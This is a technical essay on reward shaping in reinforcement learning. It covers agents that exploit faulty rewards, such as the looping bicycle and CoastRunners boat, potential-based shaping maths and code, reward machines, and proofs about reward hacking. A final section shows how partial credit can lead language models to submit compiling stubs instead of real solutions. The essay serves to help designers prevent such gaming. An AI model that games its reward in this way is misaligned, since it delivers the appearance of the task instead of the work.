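In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Each lap brings the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer to a goal outside the circle and then takes it the same distance away, but the reward function counted only the approach. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that such behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

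The best-known case is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward them for getting round it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

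*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the CoastRunners reward as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. According to OpenAI, however, the researchers added no shaping term and used the score that the game's makers had written for human players. The difference affects how the reward could be repaired. Randløv and Alstrøm could have deleted their progress term and kept the reward for reaching the goal, but deleting the targets from CoastRunners would have left no reward for racing. A reviewer should therefore apply the cycle test to borrowed scores as well as to added bonuses.

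Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the opening hours of a role-playing game in which the player's creatures lose health in battle and recover it at healing centres. The reward function gave 2 for each completed event, such as a won trainer battle or a step in a quest. It also gave 2.5 times the fraction of health restored to each creature, and subtracted nothing when health fell. An agent could earn more than the reward for an event by letting one creature get badly hurt and then healing it fully, and it could do this any number of times. Agents that began with the creature Bulbasaur reached the first milestone in 94 per cent of runs and the second in none, which Pleines and colleagues attribute to exploitation of the healing reward.

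An agent can get stuck in a loop because its reward is faulty or because it has learned too little. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that agents in the same game often fall into action loops, menu spam or aimless wandering, and they built several layers of anti-loop checks into their system. Adding up the rewards for one lap of the loop helps to tell the two causes apart.

### Repairs in code

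There are three common ways to stop an agent from earning the same progress bonus repeatedly. In this code, `distance` is the number of steps in the shortest route to the goal, and `K` is the reward for each step of progress.

```python
K = 0.1

def pay_once(state, next_state):
    # the environment sets checkpoint_paid after the first visit
    # and clears it at the start of every episode
    if next_state.at_checkpoint and not state.checkpoint_paid:
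        return 1.0
    return 0.0

def charge_for_moving_back(state, next_state):
    return K * (state.distance - next_state.distance)

def pay_for_best_distance(state, next_state):
    # best_distance is the smallest distance so far in this episode
    return K * max(0.0, state.best_distance - next_state.distance)
```

With `pay_once`, the first lap is no longer a cycle, because the agent returns to the start cell with the flag set, which is a different state. Later laps are cycles, but they give no reward. Resetting the flag between episodes is easy to get wrong. If it stays set from one episode to the next, the agent receives the bonus only in its first successful episode.

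If moving away from the goal loses as much reward as moving towards it gains, the progress rewards around any cycle add up to zero. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example in which every move is penalised by 1 and each move towards the goal earns an extra 3. One step forward and one back then gain 1 in total, so an agent can collect reward by going back and forth. Subtracting 3 for the backward step turns that gain into a loss of 2. With discounting, the simple difference in distance no longer cancels exactly. The general safe form is potential-based shaping, from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). A reviewer should also look out for a `max(0, ...)` around the difference, perhaps added to keep rewards positive, because it removes the penalty for moving back and so recreates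 the bicycle's reward function.

A penalty for moving backwards can mislead an agent when the correct route leads away from the goal for a while. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark built from the Sonic the Hedgehog games, in which moving right earns reward and moving left loses it. One level requires a long detour to the left, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to go left and come back before the total reward starts to improve again. For training, Nichol and colleagues therefore rewarded only increases in the furthest position reached so far in the episode, and they report a sizeable improvement in performance. The modified reward doesn't punish backtracking, but it also gives no information about when to backtrack.

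Another option is to penalise cycles directly. In *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (2025), agents route packets through a network. Each packet records the last two nodes it visited, and the shaping term subtracts 100 for every cycle detected. The best routing policy stays optimal because no shortest path contains a cycle. The same penalty would be unsafe in a task that requires returning to an earlier place, such as fetching a key and coming back to the door.

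### Detours for a one-time bonus

A bonus that the agent can collect only once may still be worth a detour. With `pay_once`, a completion bonus of 10 and no step penalty, the best run in the gridworld makes one lap before going to the goal, for a return of 11 in 14 steps, but the designer wanted the 10-step run. With a step penalty of c, a one-time bonus of b justifies a detour of up to b/c extra steps. A bonus of 1 and a penalty of 0.01 would justify 100 extra steps, the length of a whole episode. Either the checkpoint should lie on a route that every good run takes, or the bonus should be smaller than the total step penalty for the detour, which here is 0.04 for four extra steps at 0.01 each.

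Many small one-time bonuses can together cause the same problem. Pleines and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 0.005 for each map coordinate visited for the first time in an episode. Without this reward, the agents reached no milestones. When it was ten times larger, they did almost nothing but explore, avoided battles and menus to save steps, and rarely beat the first gym leader. Completing one event was worth as much as visiting 400 new coordinates at the original setting, but only 40 at the higher one.

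*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes a more careful design, for agents that navigate through street-level photographs. The agent reaches the goal when it comes within 100 metres of its centre. Between 200 and 100 metres from the centre, it receives early rewards that rise from zero to the full reward for arriving. To prevent the agent from collecting rewards by circling the goal, each photograph location gives a reward only once, and only if the agent is getting closer. The agent can still collect more by approaching at a slant, because it passes more locations than on a direct route, and a location 150 metres from the centre gives half the reward for arriving. However, a detour delays later rewards, because the agent receives a new goal after each success.

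### Letting the agent observe the flag

A stored flag changes the reward available to the agent, so the agent needs to observe the flag. In the gridworld with the one-time bonus, the start cell looks the same before and after the first lap. An agent that can't see the flag or the clock cannot plan to do one lap and then leave. Its best policy is to enter the loop with a probability of about 0.78 each time it is at the start. It then averages between three and four laps, only the first of which earns the bonus, for an expected return of 10.7.

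A reward is Markovian, or memoryless, if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume this. A one-time bonus breaks the assumption if the flag that records whether it has been given is stored in a private variable of the reward code. Including the flag in the state that the agent observes restores the assumption. Pleines and colleagues gave their agents a small map of the coordinates already visited and a list of completed events. The Sonic agents saw only the game's screen, which doesn't show the furthest position reached, but their training still improved. A hidden variable therefore doesn't always ruin training, but it can prevent the agent from achieving the best behaviour.

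Each independent flag doubles the number of states. Ten checkpoints that the agent can pass in any order therefore multiply it by 1,024, but if the order is fixed, a counter with 11 values is enough.

### Reward machines

A reward machine organises such flags into an explicit list of stages. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. A separate piece of code, the labelling function, reports events such as "the agent has picked up coffee". Each event can move the machine to a new state, and the state determines which rewards the agent can earn. In the paper's office example, the machine stays in its initial state until the agent picks up coffee. Reaching the office after that earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration at either stage ends the task with no reward.

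A machine for the gridworld's one-time bonus has two states besides the end.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint not yet reached | Checkpoint | Checkpoint reached | 1 |
| Checkpoint reached | Checkpoint | Checkpoint reached | 0 |
| Either | Goal | End | 10 |
| Either | Pit | End | 0 |

If no event occurs, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. The reward is memoryless once the environment's state includes the machine's state, so the agent must base its choices on the machine's state as well as the rest of the environment. Any standard learning algorithm can then handle the task.

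This format also makes the cycle test easier. Every cycle in the combined state is also a cycle in the machine, so if no cycle in the machine has a positive total reward, none in the environment does either, however large the environment is. The only cycles in this machine stay in one state, and they all give a reward of 0. The CoastRunners reward would be a machine with a single state, in which hitting a target gives a positive reward and leaves the state unchanged, so the fault would be immediately visible.

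Splitting a task into stages can reintroduce unintended incentives. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a method that trains a separate policy for each move between machine states, with a bonus for completing the move. The policy for fetching coffee learns to go to the nearest coffee station, even when using the other station would make the whole trip shorter. The method can therefore produce a worse route than learning the task as a whole.

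The machine has finite memory, so it cannot keep an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a place. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, replace the plain automaton with a monitoring language that has built-in memory and can count. Other work generates the machines automatically. *ARM-FM* (2025) repeatedly prompts a foundation model to build one from text and images, and reports that the results are readable and easy to modify. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, have a language model write the machine while a model that interprets images detects the events. In three test domains, their agents succeeded more often than agents trained with earlier rewards based on such models. Reviewers of these systems also have to check the event detector, because a false detection moves the machine to the wrong stage even if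 its table is correct.

### Tasks that no memoryless reward can express

In some environments, there are tasks for which no memoryless reward function works, whatever numbers the designer chooses. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for three ways to say what a designer wants: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories.

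"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the designer accepts only the two policies that use a different action in each state. If both policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, because a memoryless reward can't make the best action in one state depend on which action the policy uses in the other. The two policies that use the same action everywhere are then optimal too, although the designer wanted to exclude them. In another example, an agent on a grid may go in any of four directions as long as it never changes direction. If the state contains only the agent's position, no reward function makes exactly those four policies optimal. Adding the direction of the first move to the state solves this, because the reward function can then penalize moves in any other direction.

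Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that, for any finite environment, either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a full model of the environment, which a programmer has for a gridworld but seldom for a robot. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. A reward function that passes its checks in one layout may therefore need changes in another.

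Memory of past events doesn't solve every such problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that memoryless rewards with a single number per step can express almost no tasks of three further kinds: tasks that balance several objectives, tasks that depend on the designer's attitude to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent would be able to do. An example of a modal task is always keeping a way back to the start.

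## Shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged

A progress term that takes away as much for a step back as it gives for a step forward adds up to zero around any cycle, but only without discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form that also works with discounting, and proved that it never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state a score Φ, called its potential, and for each step from a state s to a state s′ the code adds

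F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a sufficiently higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with a lower potential. In the gridworld, a natural potential is minus the number of steps left to the goal, so the start has a potential of −10 and the goal has a potential of 0.

### The telescoping sum

Take a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

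[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice with the same power of γ, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. These pairs cancel, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the last state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence because it doesn't choose where it starts. In a run that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

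On the direct route at γ = 0.99, the first step earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and the rewards fall gradually to 1.00 for the step into the goal. Their discounted sum is 10. If the agent first makes one lap of the one-way loop, the first step of the lap raises the distance to the goal from 10 to 13 and earns −2.87. The other three steps earn 1.12, 1.11 and 1.10. The lap's discounted total is +0.39, but the lap also delays the shaping rewards on the way to the goal by four steps, which lowers their discounted sum by 0.39. Without discounting, the lap earns −3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0.

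The table uses γ = 0.99 and adds this shaping to the step penalty of 0.01, completion bonus of 1 and failure penalty of 1 recommended earlier.

| Run | Return without shaping | Shaping total | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.82 | 10 | 10.82 |
| One lap, then the goal | 0.75 | 10 | 10.75 |
| Endless laps | −1.00 | 10 | 9.00 |
| Straight into the pit | −1.01 | 10 | 8.99 |

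Every return rises by 10, so the order and the gaps stay the same.

### The theorem and its conditions

By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the shaping term exactly when it is optimal without it. The proof in Klassen's slides subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The result is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, so the value of every action in a state drops by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the best. The value of any policy also drops by Φ(s), so a policy that falls short of the optimum by 0.1 still falls short by 0.1 after shaping. This matters because training seldom reaches the optimum.

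The proof relies on several conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state. If it uses a flag or a counter, that has to be part of the state.
- The γ in the shaping term is the discount factor that the learning algorithm uses.
- The potential is 0 wherever an episode terminates.
- Without discounting, every policy eventually reaches a final state that gives no further reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any added term that is not potential-based may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer assumes something about the environment. A programmer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no other safe choice, but one who knows the environment has many. For example, raising the gridworld's completion bonus from 1 to 2 is not potential-based shaping, yet the direct route remains the best. In an environment where the only way to the goal passes a dangerous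 spot, the same change could make it worthwhile to take a risk that the designer would have refused.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how freely a designer can change the reward function when the environment is known. To preserve only the set of optimal policies, the designer may choose any new value for each state, as long as the optimal actions attain that value exactly and all others fall short of it. To preserve the ranking of all gambles over trajectories, the designer may only multiply all rewards by a positive number, add potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and change rewards for steps that can never occur.

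### Leaving out the discount factor

Many programmers write the shaping term as a plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This can be rewritten as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the state the agent leaves and s′ the state it enters, doesn't change the best policy. If the code omits γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, the agent receives an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. An agent that stays forever in a state with a positive potential Φ therefore collects an extra discounted reward of (1 − γ)Φ/(1 − γ) = Φ.

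Suppose the programmer uses Φ = 10 − distance in the gridworld, with a potential of 0 at the goal because the episode terminates there. The cell beside the goal has a potential of 9. With the correct term at γ = 0.99, the agent receives a shaping reward of −0.09 for each step it waits in that cell, which adds up to −9 after discounting if it waits for ever. Entering the goal also gives −9, so the completion bonus makes entering the better choice. With the plain difference, waiting gives a shaping reward of 0, while entering the goal still gives −9. The return for waiting there for ever is then about 7.6, compared with 1.2 for finishing.

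When the potential is negative, such as minus the distance, the same omission acts as a step penalty that grows with distance. The penalty totals 0.44 on the direct route but only about 0.1 on the way into the pit, so it makes quitting slightly more attractive.

The error also arises when the shaping code has its own copy of γ. If the code uses 0.99 and someone raises the training value to 0.999, the leftover reward is (0.99 − 0.999)Φ(s′) per step. With Φ equal to minus the distance, standing still at the start earns 0.1 in shaping at every step. This was harmless at γ = 0.99 because the discounted shaping total was 10 for every run, but at γ = 0.999 the total for standing still is 100. If the time limit counts as truncation, standing still returns about 90 after step penalties, compared with about 11 for the direct route.

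### Potentials at the end of an episode

In the telescoping sum, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the run ends, which the agent can influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

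The error appears in a gridworld with a second pit beside the goal, 9 steps from the start. If the code uses coordinates to compute Φ = 10 − distance to the goal, the pit has a potential of 9, and an agent that falls in earns 9 in shaping reward. The table gives undiscounted returns, with the time limit counted as the end of the task.

| Run | Potential 0 at every ending | Potential never set to 0 | Potential 0 only at the goal |
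|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.90 | 10.90 | 0.90 |
| Into the pit beside the goal | −1.09 | 7.91 | 7.91 |
| Waiting beside the goal to step 100 | −1.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Standing still at the start | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

If the code never sets the potential to 0, reaching the goal still earns the most, but falling into the pit now earns far more than standing still. An agent that often slips near the goal would earn more than one that stays out of danger. Setting the potential to 0 only at the goal is worse, because falling into the pit and waiting then both earn more than reaching the goal. This can easily happen when the code checks for success but not for failure, which also ends the episode.

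Grześ also examined an older remedy, which keeps the potentials unchanged but gives no shaping reward on the last step. It fails because the sum of shaping rewards then ends at the potential of the second-to-last state, and those potentials can differ in the same way. Treating Φ(s_N) as 0 in the last step does work. He also extended the argument to several agents that learn together, where a nonzero final potential can create a new equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

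Grześ requires a potential of 0 wherever a run stops, including when a step limit truncates it, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) repeats the rule. This is correct if the algorithm counts the future after the limit as zero. An algorithm that handles truncation properly instead adds its estimate of the future, which in the shaped task is already lower by Φ(s_N). Once discounted by γ, this reduction cancels the γΦ(s_N) in the last shaping reward. Setting the potential to 0 at the limit removes the γΦ(s_N) but not the reduction, which leaves an error of −γΦ(s_N). The code should therefore set the potential to 0 exactly where the algorithm sets the future value to 0.

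```python
def shaping(state, next_state, future_is_zero, gamma):
    # gamma: read it from the training configuration, never a copy
    # future_is_zero: True on termination, and on truncation only if
    # the learning algorithm adds no estimate of later rewards
    next_potential = 0.0 if future_is_zero else potential(next_state)
    return gamma * next_potential - potential(state)
```

The function takes both states as arguments so that it doesn't have to store the last potential between steps. Code that does store it must replace it at every reset, or the first step of a new episode will subtract a potential left over from the previous episode. Some simulators also reset automatically and return the first state of the next episode as `next_state`, which would add the wrong potential if the algorithm relies on truncation.

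### Clipping and potentials that change

Some training code clips rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, to keep learning stable. This can stop the shaping rewards around a loop from cancelling out. In the gridworld without discounting, the shaping rewards for a lap are −3, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to zero. Clipping reduces the deduction on entering the loop from 3 to 1, so each lap now earns 2. An agent can make 22 laps before going to the goal and collect 44 in extra shaping rewards. A designer who clips rewards should therefore first choose a potential whose steps all fit inside the range.

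Normalising rewards carries a similar risk. Dividing every reward by the same number is harmless, but if the divisor changes between the step that adds a potential and the step that subtracts it, the two no longer cancel. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods whose rewards change during training. He notes that whether the guarantee still holds depends on parts of modern training systems such as reward normalisation, replay buffers and learned value estimates.

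The potential itself can change during training, for example because it comes from a neural network that is still learning. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if the code uses

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where each potential is the one in force when the agent arrived in that state. The value that the code adds on arrival is then the value that it subtracts one step later. A programmer who computes both potentials with the newest network breaks this. If the network has meanwhile raised the potential of s from 5 to 6, the agent received 5 on arriving and loses 6 on leaving, before discounting. A replay buffer, which stores past steps so that the algorithm can train on them again, can cause the same mismatch when it keeps shaping rewards from different stages of training. Bahrpeyma also counts it as an open question how fast a shaping reward can change before it destabilises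 the learner.

### Advice about actions

A designer may find it easier to say which actions look good than to score states. Wiewiora and others extended potentials to state-action pairs, with F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The value the agent learns for each action then drops by that action's potential, so the drop can now differ between actions in the same state. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it compares actions.

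Without this correction, the advice discourages the action it is meant to encourage. At the start of the gridworld, moving towards the goal has an undiscounted value of 0.90, and waiting one step before leaving has a value of 0.89. If the designer recommends moving by giving it a potential of 1 and waiting a potential of 0, the learned values become −0.10 for moving and 0.89 for waiting, so an agent that ignores the correction waits.

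Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to make this work for any advice. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, trains a second value function on the advice with its sign reversed and uses the result as a changing potential over states and actions. They claimed the method needed no correction if this potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this is false. The telescoping sum leaves the potential at the current time rather than its initial value, and training has already moved the current potential away from zero.

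Behboudian and colleagues first replicated the favourable results. In a 20 by 20 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal in the bottom right corner, an agent advised to move right or down learned faster than one without advice. Advice also sped up learning to balance a pole on a cart. Because the advice was good in both tasks, the experiments could not reveal that bad advice changes the policy the agent learns. Adding the missing correction restored the guarantee, but good advice no longer sped up learning.

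Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) does not use potentials. The agent learns separate values for the task and for the advice, and chooses actions by the task value plus the advice value times a weight. The weight starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no influence after C episodes. In the original experiments, the agent learned faster with useful advice and still reached the optimal policy with misleading advice. The guarantee applies only after the advice has faded out, so the schedule has to leave enough training time to unlearn bad habits. An agent that stopped exploring while it followed the advice may not unlearn them.

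### Exploration bonuses

Bonuses that reward an agent for finding something new have the same problem. Random network distillation (RND) trains a network to predict the output of a fixed random network and gives the agent a bonus wherever the prediction is poor, which is mostly in unfamiliar states. Such a bonus depends on the whole history of training, and an agent can pursue it at the expense of the task.

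*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier ways to stop intrinsic-motivation bonuses from changing the best policy. Potential-based intrinsic motivation adds the bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all on the last step. Generalized reward matching can subtract each one sooner, after a fixed delay. Because of discounting, a later deduction has to be larger than the bonus it cancels. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 takes a deduction of about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps.

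Forbes and colleagues tested both methods and PIES on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent rarely scores without an exploration bonus. None of the three did better than RND alone, although RND doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. The first method's enormous deductions in long episodes may partly explain its result. PIES has a different drawback, since it removes the bonus entirely before training ends.

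An alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would alter which action is best. The agent keeps separate estimates of the task reward and the bonus it expects. If the bonus would lift a worse action above the best one for the task, ADOPS cuts the bonus until the action falls just short. It raises the bonus when an action that is best for the task would otherwise lose its place. For example, if two actions have task values of 0.90 and 0.89 and only the worse one earns a bonus of 0.5, ADOPS cuts that bonus to slightly less than 0.01.

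In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS outperformed RND alone and the other three methods. Forbes and colleagues also prove that every non-trivial environment has some harmless shaping rewards that are not potential-based, which is consistent with that form being necessary only in a narrow sense. The proof for ADOPS assumes the true values of states and actions, but a running system has only estimates. These can be badly wrong early in training, and a reviewer cannot verify them by reading the code, whereas a reviewer can check the guarantee for a fixed potential that way.

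### Learning speed and the size of the potential

The theorem is about which policy is optimal and doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent shaped with a fixed potential makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates include that potential. Shaping therefore gives the agent an initial guess about which states are good, which reduces the exploration it needs unless the guess is bad and has to be unlearned.

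The best potential would be the true optimal value of each state. The optimal value in the shaped task would then be 0 everywhere, and any mistake would immediately produce a negative reward. Ng, Harada and Russell approximated this in a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and moves went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, otherwise in a random one. They estimated the expected number of steps to the goal as the distance divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. For a task where the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, they based the potential on the number of flags still missing. They reported substantial reductions in learning time.

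Müller and Kudenko found that even a perfect potential can fail in practice. They gave an agent the true optimal values as its potential in a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the initial value estimates. With initial estimates of −1 or 1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With estimates of 0, it found good routes quickly but took much longer to settle. Setting the estimates just 0.01 away from zero avoided this delay. The agent compares the shaped rewards with its initial estimates, and when those estimates are far off, the comparison doesn't clearly distinguish good steps from bad ones.

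Changing the initial estimates of a neural network is awkward, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode. They choose b so that the shifted rewards match the initial estimates. They tested the approach in gridworlds and on two standard control tasks, Cart Pole and Mountain Car.

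This also explains why a plain survival bonus is unsafe. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 per step is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of −10, but without the correction at the end of the episode. With that correction, the agent would receive 10 instead of 0.1 on the final step, however the episode ended, so it would lose nothing by finishing early.

That shaping reward can mislead an agent early in training. With Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal, falling into the gridworld's pit earns about 10 in shaping on the last step, far more than the failure penalty. An agent whose estimates start at 0 sees this large reward two steps from the start, before it has learned that every other run collects the same shaping total more slowly. With Φ = 10 − distance, the problem occurs at the goal instead, where the final step earns 1 − 9 = −8.

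Müller and Kudenko derive bounds that avoid both problems. When initial estimates are 0 and a reward of 1 is given only at the goal, the potential should stay between 0 and 1. In the gridworld, Φ = (10 − distance)/10 nearly meets this condition, but it is slightly below 0 in places farther from the goal than the start. The step into the goal then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and falling into the pit earns about −1. In general, a potential should not exceed the completion bonus, because the incentive to finish has to come from the outcome reward.

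Adding a large constant to the potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can also make the shaping reward penalise steps towards the goal. At γ = 0.99, a step from a potential of 190 to 191 earns 0.99 × 191 − 190 = −0.91. An increase in potential earns a positive shaping reward only if it exceeds (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential, which is 1.92 in this example.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping terms with ordinary ones for a simulated humanoid robot, and found that the potential-based terms made training converge only marginally faster. But they were less sensitive to their scale, which made them easier to tune. That robustness may matter more to a reviewer than speed, since engineers often change the weights on shaping terms without recalculating the returns.

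### A wrong outcome reward stays wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves any mistakes in the outcome reward. A warehouse robot scores 4.2 on a run where it cracks a parcel and 3.8 on a careful run. Any correct shaping term adds the same amount to both, so the careless run still scores 0.4 higher.

A safety penalty written as a potential has no lasting effect either. Suppose the programmer lowers the potential by 2 once the robot cracks a parcel. The robot loses 2 at that point but gets 2 back when the episode ends and the potential returns to 0, so the optimal policy still cracks the parcel. A penalty meant to change behaviour belongs in the outcome reward.

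*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a simplified outcome reward that roughly agrees with the designer's wishes is safe. It compares a true reward function with a proxy, the one that training actually uses. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the two functions rank in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. With an unhackable proxy, raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

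They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted and the rewards as weights. Small changes to a random policy can move these visit counts in every direction that the environment allows. Unless one function's return is constant or both returns increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

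The theorem still applies even if we consider only policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But for a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, as long as the policies don't all behave alike.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. If the owner values all three equally, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning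 the last one alone.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even when training would never reach the two policies concerned, or when their true returns hardly differ. A hackable pair may therefore never lead to reward hacking. But hackability does mean that no one can certify a simplified reward function as safe under all possible optimisation, so safety has to come from limits on the policies or on the amount of training.

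Later work holds proxies to a less strict standard. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy can misrank many policies and still pass this test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves, under the assumptions of its main theorem, that its repaired reward functions are not hackable. The strength of that guarantee depends on the base policy, since a policy trained on the repaired reward may still do no better than the base policy it was meant to improve on.

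## Partial credit, format and length terms in training language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks whose answers a program, called the verifier, can check, such as mathematics problems, code with tests, and formal proofs. The model is the policy, each token it writes (a word or part of a word) is a step, and the whole response is the trajectory. The reward function usually scores the response once, after the last token, so the return equals that score.

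A correctness test supplies most of that number. Programmers often add credit for a valid format, for code that compiles or for passing some of the tests. They may also charge for length, or for each call to a tool such as a code interpreter. A reward function for programming tasks might look like this:

```python
BUILD_CREDIT = 0.3
TOKEN_COST = 0.0001

def reward(response):
    code = extract_code(response)
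    if code is None or not compiles(code):
        return 0.0
    if not passes_all_tests(code):
        return BUILD_CREDIT
    return 1.0 - TOKEN_COST * count_tokens(response)
```

| Term | Counterpart | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full correctness | Completion bonus | Too rare to learn from |
| Valid format, compiling code, some tests passed | Subgoal bonus | The model stops at the subgoal |
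| Charge per token | Step penalty | The model answers too early |
| Charge per tool call | Step penalty on one kind of action | The model skips its checks |
| Penalty for reaching the length limit | Failure penalty | The model guesses instead of finishing |

The function runs only once per response, so the model can't collect the compilation credit twice. But because the terms interact, a correct response of more than 7,000 tokens earns less than 0.3, which ranks it below a one-line program that compiles and does nothing.

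### The safe stub

Suppose the model can get a reward of 0.3 by writing a stub, a minimal program that always compiles but never solves the task. A real attempt succeeds with probability q, for a reward of 1, and otherwise fails to compile and gets 0. Ignoring the length penalty, the expected reward of a real attempt is q, so the stub has a higher expected reward whenever q is below 0.3.

If a failed attempt still compiles with probability m, the honest attempt earns more when

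q > 0.3(1 − m)/(1 − 0.3m).

The threshold falls to 0.18 at m = 0.5 and to 0.04 at m = 0.9. The stub therefore offers little advantage to a model that already writes code that compiles. The incentive to write the stub is strongest for weak models, which partial credit is supposed to help.

The training algorithm adds a complication. Many of these systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a variant of it. The model writes a group of responses to the same task, often 8 or 16, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

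advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that in a group of K responses, k are correct and earn 1, s are stubs and earn p, and the rest earn 0. A stub has a positive advantage when p > k/(K − s), meaning that its credit exceeds the success rate of the genuine attempts. With three stubs, one correct program and four failures, that rate is 0.2, so a credit of 0.3 makes stubs more likely and a credit of 0.1 makes them less likely.

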